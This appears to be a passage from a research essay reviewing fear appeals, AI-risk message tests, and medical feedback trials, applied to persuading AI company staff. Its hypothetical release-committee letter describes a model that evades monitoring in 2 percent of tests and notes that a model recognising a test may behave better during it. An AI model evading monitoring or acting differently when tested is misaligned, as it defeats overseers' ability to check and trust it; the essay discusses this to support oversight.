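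It is less clear whether frightening messages harm people who feel helpless. Frightened people with high efficacy did 0.31 more than unfrightened people, and 0.71 more than frightened people with low efficacy. If efficacy made no difference to unfrightened people, then frightened people with low efficacy did about 0.40 less than they would have done unfrightened. But Peters and colleagues did not find a reliable effect of threat when efficacy was low, and with so few studies the drop could be due to chance.

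Individual experiments in the larger review differ on whether frightening messages work best when people are also told they can act. In one from 2000, researchers tried to persuade people with bulimia to seek help. Some heard that asking for help would be easy, and others that it would be hard to admit the problem to a stranger. The more frightening message increased help-seeking by 1.40 standard deviations in the first group and reduced it by 0.60 in the second, although each comparison involved only 22 people and the reduction was not statistically significant. But in a 1987 experiment on exercise, a more threatening message had its largest effect, 1.42, on women who had read nothing about efficacy.

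### Saying that the action works

Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, examined the two kinds of efficacy separately in 158 comparisons that excluded attitudes. Fear appeals had an effect of 0.35 when they said that the recommended action worked and 0.18 when they did not mention whether it worked. Telling readers that they could carry out the action made no detectable difference.

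The second finding is weaker than it looks. Only one study in the collection varied the two kinds of information independently. It concerned tetanus injections, and few people need reassurance that they can manage one. The review is also not independent of the earlier one, because Albarracín worked on both and they share many studies.

Response efficacy is hard to provide for a threat like AI. A doctor can truthfully say that a vaccine prevents tetanus, but a campaigner can truthfully say only that a law might prevent a catastrophe and that many letters to senators would make the law more likely. The closest messages to this in Bigsby and Albarracín's data are those about the environment, which had an average effect of only 0.06, compared with 0.55 for messages about cancer. Tannenbaum and colleagues, who also counted attitudes, put the effect of messages about the environment and society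 at 0.24. Neither figure is precise, because they are based on only 11 and 13 comparisons, but messages about AI will probably have less effect than messages about cancer.

Making a moderately frightening message more frightening doesn't seem to help. In 21 samples that compared at least three levels of fear, the most frightening messages did no better than the moderate ones. The action a message recommends seems to matter more. Fear appeals had about twice the effect when they recommended doing something once, such as getting a vaccination, as when they recommended something people have to keep doing, such as exercising (0.43 compared with 0.21). Signing a petition is a one-time action like getting vaccinated, while campaigning for years takes repeated effort, as exercise does.

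Few researchers check whether people do what they say they will. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found only one that measured behaviour. In that study, adding a fear appeal to a flipchart did not lead more people to have a tetanus vaccination. Fear appeals don't always change intentions either. In *Are Fear Campaigns Effective for Increasing Adherence to COVID-Related Mitigation Measures?*, people who read a more threatening article reported no stronger intentions to follow the rules. But the article had raised their sense of threat by only about a tenth of a standard deviation, so this was a weak test.

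### Doom in 63 countries

The 63-country climate experiment is more informative because Vlasceanu and colleagues measured belief, policy support, willingness to share information and effort in the same people. One of the 11 interventions was a "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of climate change. The comparison group read a literary passage.

| Outcome | Intervention with the largest gain | Gain |
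|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change | Making it feel closer | 2.3% |
| Support for climate policies | Writing a letter for a child to read in the future | 2.6% |
| Willingness to share information online | The doom message | 12.1% |
| Pages of work to pay for trees | None | – |

Of the 11 messages, the doom message increased sharing by far the most, but people who read it did less work to pay for trees. Among people who had doubted climate change, it increased willingness to share information but reduced support for climate policies.

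The task was deliberately tedious. Participants searched pages of numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit, and each completed page paid for one tree, up to a maximum of eight. More than half of the comparison group finished all eight pages and could not have done any more, so an increase in effort was harder to detect than a decrease.

One explanation for the drop in effort, based on Witte's model, is that people who have just read about a collapsing climate may see planting a few trees as pointless. But writing to a child and reading an appeal to work together also reduced tree planting, and neither is especially frightening. These interventions also took longer than most, so participants may have run out of time or patience. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for the time spent on each intervention, some of the reductions remained, but five other interventions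 appeared to increase tree planting. One of these, the message about how many compatriots saw climate change as an emergency, had seemed not to help before the adjustment. The adjustment isn't fully reliable, because people who read slowly and carefully may also be more willing to do tedious work.

The intervention closest to a hopeful message was meant to show that collective action can succeed. It increased support for climate policies but did not increase tree planting, even after the adjustment for time. The experiment suggests that neither fear nor hope gets people to make much more effort, so it does not suggest that campaigners should replace fear with hope.

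Belief, sharing and effort are still correlated across people. Those who supported climate policies more also tended to plant more trees, whichever message they had read. But the experiment shows that a message that increases support may not increase effort. Someone who already cares about the climate may both support a carbon tax and work to plant trees, while a message may make someone else slightly keener on the tax without changing what they do.

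In a related study, behavioural scientists predicted the effects on belief and policy support better than the public did, but neither group accurately predicted the effects on tree planting. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, which similarly compares many interventions, reports that telling people about their own carbon footprint did not change their behaviour, although major environmental agencies promote such feedback.

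### Which AI messages people prefer

Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages about AI on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four of the 18 messages and chose the most and the least compelling. The researchers wanted to find out which messages would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

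Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by messages about children. Messages about existential risk scored lowest overall, and lowest or second lowest in most demographic groups. People aged 18 to 24 ranked them fourth of six.

This method measures only relative preference. Without a group that saw no messages, the test can't show whether the existential risk messages moved people a little, left them unmoved or put them off. It also didn't measure actions, such as signing a petition. With only three messages per theme, one badly worded message can lower a theme's score. This happened to mental health, which would have had an average score without a line about an AI therapist.

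The researchers also had a stake in the result. They work for the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. The Seismic Foundation had already identified jobs and relationships, including children's, as promising themes in a survey that June. The researchers hope that public pressure over jobs and children will lead to safety tests, independent audits and liability rules that also reduce catastrophic risks, so they were not trying to dismiss the danger of extinction.

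Their own evidence gives some reason to doubt this plan. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs, but they rarely connected the danger to politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Someone who responds to a message about AI by taking an accounting course has taken protective action, but the course does nothing to lower the risk of extinction. The researchers acknowledge that messages about children could likewise lead only to age limits for chatbots.

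Trippenbach and colleagues think extinction messages fail partly because people avoid reminders of death. Their results don't fit this very well, because the focus groups repeatedly brought up teenagers who had killed themselves after talking to chatbots, and messages about weapons of mass destruction scored higher than messages about existential risk. Tannenbaum and colleagues' data are mixed. In outcomes measured on the same day, fear appeals that mentioned death had an effect of 0.16, compared with 0.34 for those that did not, but the uncertainty ranges overlap. In outcomes measured more than two weeks later, appeals that mentioned death had an effect of 0.35. A simpler explanation, which Rethink Priorities gave for daily worry, is that job loss is easier to imagine than extinction.

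### An evening at Harvard

A longer argument may work better than a sentence. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event. The survey asked how likely it was that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies could develop it largely unimpeded.

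The average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 didn't change them. The median rose more, from 50 to 70 percent, but that makes the change look larger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, and the median can move up a whole range, in this case from "40–60%" to "60–80%", when only a few people do.

The audience had also chosen to attend a talk about AI killing everyone. Before it began, 93 percent of the 89 agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Only about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates had agreed with the same statement in 2024. Some of that gap may reflect two years of progress in AI, but an audience this interested in the subject can't show how the public would respond to the talk.

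The study had no control group either, so it is hard to tell what caused the change. People may have been persuaded by Soares's arguments or simply by spending an hour thinking about extinction. Some may have wanted to agree with the speaker, even anonymously. Another 40 people completed only the first survey, and if the unpersuaded were less likely to fill in the second, the measured rise is too large. Kestin and Soares could have dealt with some of these problems by offering places by lottery and surveying both the winners and the losers a month later.

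The talk seems to have affected newcomers most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them. These groups are tiny, but the pattern is plausible, since people who already know an argument have less to learn from hearing it again.

The Harvard result is consistent with the message test. A talk can persuade interested people that extinction is more likely, while most of the public still finds a sentence about jobs more compelling. Neither study measured whether anyone took action afterwards.

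### Measuring costly and lasting action

Researchers often settle for measuring intentions because studies of action can require many more participants. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.29 standard deviations on a rating scale, they need about 190 people in each group. If they instead counted letters to senators, and a message raised the share of people who wrote from 2 to 3 percent, they would need about 3,800 people in each group for the same chance of detecting the effect, even though a campaign would consider that increase a large success.

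In nearly 80 percent of the samples in Tannenbaum and colleagues' review, researchers measured the outcome on the day people saw the message. Effects were no smaller when they waited more than two weeks, which is encouraging, but there were only 27 such samples. Two weeks is also short compared with the years a campaign for an AI treaty might take.

A good test of messages about AI would vary the threat and the response separately. Some participants would read about the danger, some about a specific bill and why it might pass, some about both and some about neither. Everyone would get a personal link for writing to their senator, and another three months later, so that the researchers could count the letters. If Witte's model is right, describing the danger should increase letters mainly among people who also read about the bill, and messages about AI would need to include instructions, as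 emergency alerts do.

Such an experiment would still reveal little about people who build AI. A short article barely changed opinions in Field's survey of AI researchers. Many engineers already take the danger seriously, and the actions open to them, such as refusing a task, can be far riskier than writing a letter. A frightening message gives them little new information if they hold back because they believe objecting would change nothing. To test that, researchers would have to give some engineers evidence that objections at their company had worked, and then see who objects.

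## Messages that change what professionals do

Medical researchers have often recorded what doctors and nurses did at work after reading a message, not just what they intended to do. Like AI engineers, clinicians know more about the danger than the public does, and their own decisions raise or lower it. They may fail to act because responsibility is unclear, the victim is abstract, they are wrong about what their peers do, or nobody has stated the next step. Researchers seldom measured these obstacles directly, so we usually have to infer which one a message removed.

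### Signs above the soap

Grant and Hofmann (2011), in *It's Not All About Me*, compared three signs above 66 soap and gel dispensers in an American hospital. One read "Hand hygiene prevents you from catching diseases", and the second replaced "you" with "patients". The third, which the hospital's managers had written, read "Gel in, wash out". Staff used 54 percent of the soap and gel in dispensers with the patient sign over two weeks, up from 37 percent in an earlier two-week period. Use hardly changed under the other two signs.

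In a second experiment, trained observers secretly watched staff in eight units of the same hospital. In the units with the patient sign, staff cleaned their hands on 89 percent of the occasions when they should have, up from 81 percent. In the units with the personal sign, the figure stayed at 80 percent. The changes in the two groups differed by 8.8 percentage points, but the margin of error was about 14 points, so the difference could be due to chance. Both experiments ended two weeks after the signs went up, so they did not test whether any effect lasted longer.

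The obstacle was probably that staff could not easily picture a victim, since a nurse who passes on an infection may never learn of it. Grant and Hofmann suggest that the sign about staff's own health failed because they had often skipped washing without falling ill, much as years without a flood reassure people who live near a river. Not knowing what to do was probably not the problem, because "Gel in, wash out" was already an instruction.

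### Letters to high prescribers

Hallsworth, Chadborn and colleagues (2016), in *Provision of social norm feedback to high prescribers of antibiotics*, studied 1,581 general practices in England, all in the top fifth of antibiotic prescribers in their area. In autumn 2014, the Chief Medical Officer, Sally Davies, wrote to doctors in half of these practices to tell them that their practice prescribed more antibiotics than 80 percent of local practices. She suggested that they advise patients on looking after themselves, offer delayed prescriptions, and discuss the issue with colleagues.

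Over the next six months, patients of these practices received 3.3 percent fewer antibiotics than patients of the other practices. That came to about 73,000 fewer prescriptions, at a cost of 6p for each one avoided. Posters and leaflets for patients, which the researchers tested in the same practices, had no significant effect.

The letter may have worked because it corrected a false idea of what peers do, because it gave doctors a next step, or because of who signed it. Every letter had all three elements, so the trial can't separate their effects.

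Davies kept writing to high prescribers every winter, and an evaluation of the 2016–17 letter found a similar reduction of 3.7 percent. But Gold, Sallis and colleagues (2022) had less success with new versions in three trials across 1,851 practices, reported in *Using text and charts to provide social norm feedback to general practices*. A letter about broad-spectrum antibiotics, which are especially important in spreading resistance, did not reduce their share of prescriptions, and adding a bar chart to the usual letter made no difference. In *Provision of social norms feedback to general practices*, a letter to practices whose prescribing had been rising also failed, possibly because it was sent in March, when most of the winter's coughs and colds were over.

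An Australian letter that showed doctors their own prescribing reduced it by 12.3 percent. The English data covered only whole practices, and in a practice with five doctors, each can assume that the other four are the problem. The Australian letter may therefore also have made each doctor's responsibility clearer. It included a bar chart, but the English result suggests that the chart was not why it worked.

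### Written reasons and top performers

Most clinicians already know that antibiotics don't cure colds. *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment*, the plan for a large American trial, points out that education will have limited effect if ignorance isn't the cause of bad prescribing. Daniella Meeker and her colleagues, who published the trial's results in 2016, randomly assigned 47 practices to receive up to three interventions for 18 months and counted how often clinicians prescribed antibiotics for respiratory infections that didn't warrant them.

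| Intervention | Obstacle it addressed | Fall beyond that in the control group (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians had to write a justification, which went into the patient's record | Unclear responsibility | 7.0 points (2.9 to 9.1) |
| Emails told clinicians whether they were among the top performers | False idea of what peers do | 5.2 points (1.6 to 6.9) |
| The computer suggested alternatives to antibiotics | No stated next step | 5.0 points (−0.1 to 7.8) |

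In the main analysis, which compared trends over time, the first two effects were clear and the third was not. But the three estimates are too close for the trial to show that one approach is better than another. A year after the interventions ended, the same team found a clear lasting effect only for peer comparison.

Prescribing also fell by 11 percentage points in the control group. The Hospitalist's *Even modest reductions are important* notes that these clinicians knew someone was monitoring their prescribing. In a smaller pilot, *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, the rate fell even more, from 25 to 5 percent, with no significant link to any of the three interventions. A company that started asking engineers for written justifications, without a comparison group, could easily see a similar fall and attribute it to the new requirement.

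### A death in one's own practice

Doctor, Nguyen and colleagues (2018), in *Opioid Prescribing Decreases After Learning of a Patient's Fatal Overdose*, tested a more personal message. According to USC Schaeffer Center's *Informing Clinicians of a Patient's Fatal Overdose Changes Their Prescriber Behavior*, the trial covered 861 clinicians in San Diego County who had prescribed to 170 people who later died of overdoses. Half received a supportive letter from the county medical examiner that told them of the death and gave advice on safe prescribing. Over the next three months, the amount of opioids they prescribed fell by almost 10 percent relative to the control group. *Effect of Prescriber Notifications of Patient's Fatal Overdose on Opioid Prescribing* (Doctor, Stewart and colleagues, 2023) put the reduction at 7.1 percent between four and twelve months after the letter, with an interval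 from 0.4 to 13.8 percent.

The letter was about a victim the clinicians had met. Jason Doctor, who led the trial, told KFF Health News in *Clinicians Who Learn Of A Patient's Opioid Death Modestly Cut Back* that statistics always feel as if they describe somewhere else. Identifying a victim had almost no effect on donations in the large studies, but those donors had no part in the victim's trouble, whereas each clinician learned that their own patient had died after they prescribed opioids. Each death involved about five prescribers on average, so the letter also made it harder for clinicians to assume that the problem lay with someone else.

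The letter also filled a gap in clinicians' experience. The patients who return for appointments are alive, so clinicians who judge by them will think opioids are safer than they are. Still, Doctor and his co-authors accept that clinicians may have responded to feeling watched or to an official's authority.

*A randomized trial looking at planning prompts to reduce opioid prescribing* (Doctor, Kelley and colleagues, 2024) then tested the effect of telling clinicians what to do next. All 541 clinicians in the study, which took place in Los Angeles County, received a letter about a patient's death. For about half, the letter also included a plan to keep the recommendations close when their next patient came in with pain. These clinicians reduced their opioid prescribing by 13 percent more than those whose letter had no plan.

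Surprisingly, adding one instruction to the letter had at least as much effect as sending the original letter had compared with sending none. The researchers had also planned the trial to detect a difference of 50 percent. Another team should repeat the trial before anyone relies on the figure.

### What feedback usually achieves

The best-known trials may be unusually successful. Cochrane's *Audit and feedback*, a review updated in 2026 to cover trials published up to June 2020, gives a better idea of what to expect. In audit and feedback, someone measures a professional's work against a standard and shows them the result. The review found 292 randomised trials, mostly of doctors. In the 177 that allowed a suitable comparison, the median improvement was 2.7 percentage points, and about a quarter of the results showed no gain. The average, weighted towards larger trials, was 6.2 points. So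 if 60 out of 100 patients were already getting the recommended care, feedback would typically raise that to between 63 and 66.

Feedback worked better when it covered one person's work instead of a team's, compared that person with top performers or a benchmark, involved a colleague the person knew, and came with a plan for improving. Comparing people with the average of all their peers made no significant difference. Repeated feedback had smaller effects, contrary to what the reviewers expected. These patterns come mainly from comparing different trials, so they could reflect other differences between the trials. For example, researchers may repeat feedback more often when a habit is hard to change.

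### AI researchers as an audience

Much less is known about how to persuade AI researchers. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 of them about the future of AI and its risks, choosing 92 at random from people who had submitted papers to two leading conferences. For *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling* (2022), Gates and Collin Burns then asked 28 machine-learning researchers to read and rate several introductions to AI safety. Gates reports that they preferred texts aimed at machine-learning researchers. These texts tended to be more technical and less philosophical, and to be written by people in the field.

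That study is now mainly of historical interest. It was a small pilot, and its participants had never used a capable AI agent, so researchers might judge the same texts differently today. The technical texts also tended to come from fellow researchers, so it is unclear whether readers responded to the argument or the author. The study measured what people liked and agreed with, not whether they changed what they did at work. In Field's more recent survey, short articles barely changed opinions.

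Many researchers already believed that safety matters. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* found that a strong majority of 524 people who had published at two leading conferences wanted safety research to have higher priority. The 1,386 employees who signed the July 2026 statement on slowing automated AI research had already taken a public position. For people like these, a message about a decision they control may be more useful than another argument that the danger is real.

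### Rewriting a general warning

A typical warning, such as "AI models are learning to evade human oversight, and the field must act before it is too late," makes no particular person responsible for acting. A writer could instead address it to someone at the imaginary company described earlier, where a new model evaded monitoring in 2 percent of tests.

> To the chair of the release committee: The new model evaded monitoring in 20 of 1,000 test runs. Our best competitor's model did so in 3 of 1,000 on the same test. Hospitals are due to start using the new model in June, and their staff will be unable to tell when it evades monitoring. The company can't release it without your signature. In January, you and the safety team agreed that you would not sign if the rate was above 5 in 1,000. When the release form reaches you, please return it to the training team and write your reason in the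 release record. If you sign it instead, please write your reason there. We will repeat the test by 12 May and review the decision with you on 14 May.

The table shows the evidence behind each change. "Close" means that researchers have tested something similar on clinicians.

| Change | Finding behind it | Support |
|---|---|---|
| One reader, who controls the decision | Feedback worked better when it covered one person's work (Cochrane) | Close |
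| The company's own test result | Clinicians responded to a death in their own practice (Doctor and colleagues) | Analogy, since nobody has been harmed yet |
| Comparison with the best competitor | Comparison with top performers was more effective (Cochrane) | Close |
| Mention of the hospitals | Signs about patients worked better than signs about staff (Grant and Hofmann) | Close |
| An action for when the form arrives | Adding a plan to the overdose letter increased its effect (Doctor and colleagues) | Close, but one trial |
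| A written reason | Justifications in the patient's record reduced prescribing (Meeker and colleagues) | Close |
| A threshold agreed in advance | Doctors who displayed a commitment prescribed fewer antibiotics | Analogy |
| A date for review | Plans tied to a particular occasion can help people act | Analogy |

Even the most relevant evidence comes from medicine, so the whole message would need testing at AI companies. It isn't meant to be frightening, although fear should do less harm with a reader who can clearly act.

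The evidence for the threshold comes from a trial of "commitment letters", as Healio's *'Nudges' lower rates of inappropriate antibiotic prescriptions* (2016) calls them. These were posters displayed in examination rooms during the cold and flu season, on which doctors promised to avoid unnecessary antibiotics. The trial involved only 14 clinicians, who made a general promise rather than agreeing to a number.

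Setting the number early would also have given the imaginary committee a fixed limit. Without one, the committee asked only whether the new model was riskier than the last, so each model became the standard for the next. In January, the chair also doesn't know which limit would allow the June release, so she has less reason to prefer a lenient one. Similarly, in the lawsuit experiment, people agreed more about the evidence if they read it before learning which side they were on.

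The agreement has to specify the test as well as the limit. A model that evades monitoring in 2 percent of runs has a 13 percent chance of completing 100 runs without evading it, but almost no chance of completing 1,000. A model that can recognise a test may also behave better during it than it will in a hospital. People can also waive a limit, as NASA did when it restricted shuttle launches and then waived the restriction before each flight that followed. The written reason would at least show who waived the limit and why.

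### Differences between prescribing and catastrophe

Doctors prescribe so often that researchers can measure small changes in prescribing. Hallsworth and his co-authors could detect a difference of 3.3 percent because the practices that got the letter accounted for more than two million antibiotic prescriptions in six months. AI companies make far fewer release decisions. If a message doubled the share of releases that committees sent back, from 10 to 20 percent, researchers would need about 200 releases in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change. They could count smaller decisions, such as whether engineers report a fault, but they would then have to show that those decisions affect the risk of a catastrophe.

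Clinicians also agree much more about the facts. A doctor may think a particular patient needs antibiotics, but few doctors think antibiotics cure colds. The chair may think a model that evades monitoring in a test is dangerous, or that the test is unrealistic, and some experts would agree with her either way. If she blocks the release and nothing goes wrong, she may never learn whether she prevented a disaster.

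Employers' incentives are probably the biggest difference between English doctors and staff at AI companies. The doctors generally earn nothing extra for prescribing antibiotics, and by 2016 the health service was rewarding a 1 percent reduction in prescribing. At an AI company, delaying a release can cost money and let competitors catch up. A message that works when the employer welcomes the change may fail if acting on it means defying the employer.

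### When to change rules or incentives instead

A better-worded message won't help much if the chair already thinks the rate is too high but expects to lose her job for refusing to sign. The company could protect her by stopping the chief executive from dismissing her over a safety decision, or by no longer tying her bonus to release dates. Leaders can also change what counts as good work, as they did at NASA, where staff who heard more about safety recognised more near misses. If the company fears losing to less careful rivals, a law that sets the same limit for every company would do more than a message to any one chair.

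Mentioning a legal duty can also make a message more effective. Sacarny, Avilova and colleagues (2025), in *Prescription Drug Monitoring Program Reminder Emails, Program Use, and Prescribing*, studied 7,872 Minnesota clinicians who had neglected a state database of patients' prescriptions for opioids and other controlled drugs. Over the next 60 days, 12 percent of those who got no email did what the state wanted, such as opening an account or searching the database. The figure was 26 percent among those who got an email about the clinical benefits and 38 percent among those who got one about the legal requirement.

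But although clinicians did more of the checks that the law required, neither email changed the prescribing decisions that those checks were meant to improve. An AI company could similarly run every required test, file every report and still release the same models on the same dates. The law was also already in force before the emails, and these clinicians had not been following it.

Evidence on stricter opioid rules is mixed. Doctor and colleagues noted in 2018 that mandatory limits on opioids had not been shown to have much impact, while Sacarny and colleagues cite growing evidence that requiring clinicians to check prescription databases makes prescribing safer. A rule for AI companies would therefore need its own evaluation, preferably one that measures which models the companies release as well as how many forms they complete.

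### Persuasion that outruns the evidence

These trials measured whether professionals did what the sender wanted, but did not show that it was the right thing to do. Hallsworth and colleagues did not measure patients' health, and Doctor and colleagues could not tell whether their letters in Los Angeles prevented overdoses. Some of the opioids that doctors stopped prescribing may have been relieving serious pain.

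Even an accurate message can imply more than the evidence supports. The English practices did prescribe more antibiotics than 80 percent of their neighbours, but a doctor quoted in The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Reminder letters sent to GP practices cut antibiotic prescribing by 3.3%* objected that high prescribers may have different patients. The researchers had adjusted for patients' age and sex, but a practice near a closed coal mine might still treat more people with lung disease. A clinician who reads that a patient has died may feel to blame, although prescription opioids were the primary cause of only 56 percent of the deaths in the San Diego trial.

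The problem is worse when the danger is in dispute. Someone who is sure that AI threatens everyone may feel justified in overstating the evidence, since even a small reduction in the risk would be worth a great deal. But a person who is wrong about the danger can reason the same way, and readers who discover the exaggeration will be slower to believe the next warning.

Campaigners who keep only the texts that readers like or find persuasive may also end up with ones that hardly mention the most pressing concerns. A commenter on *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling* hoped for texts that would both persuade machine-learning researchers and state those concerns directly.

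The message to the chair avoids some of this. She can check the test results, and she can sign if she writes down why. The threshold also applies to the people who sent the message. If the rate falls to 3 in 1,000 when they repeat the test in May, they can't use the result as a reason to block the release, even if they are still worried.
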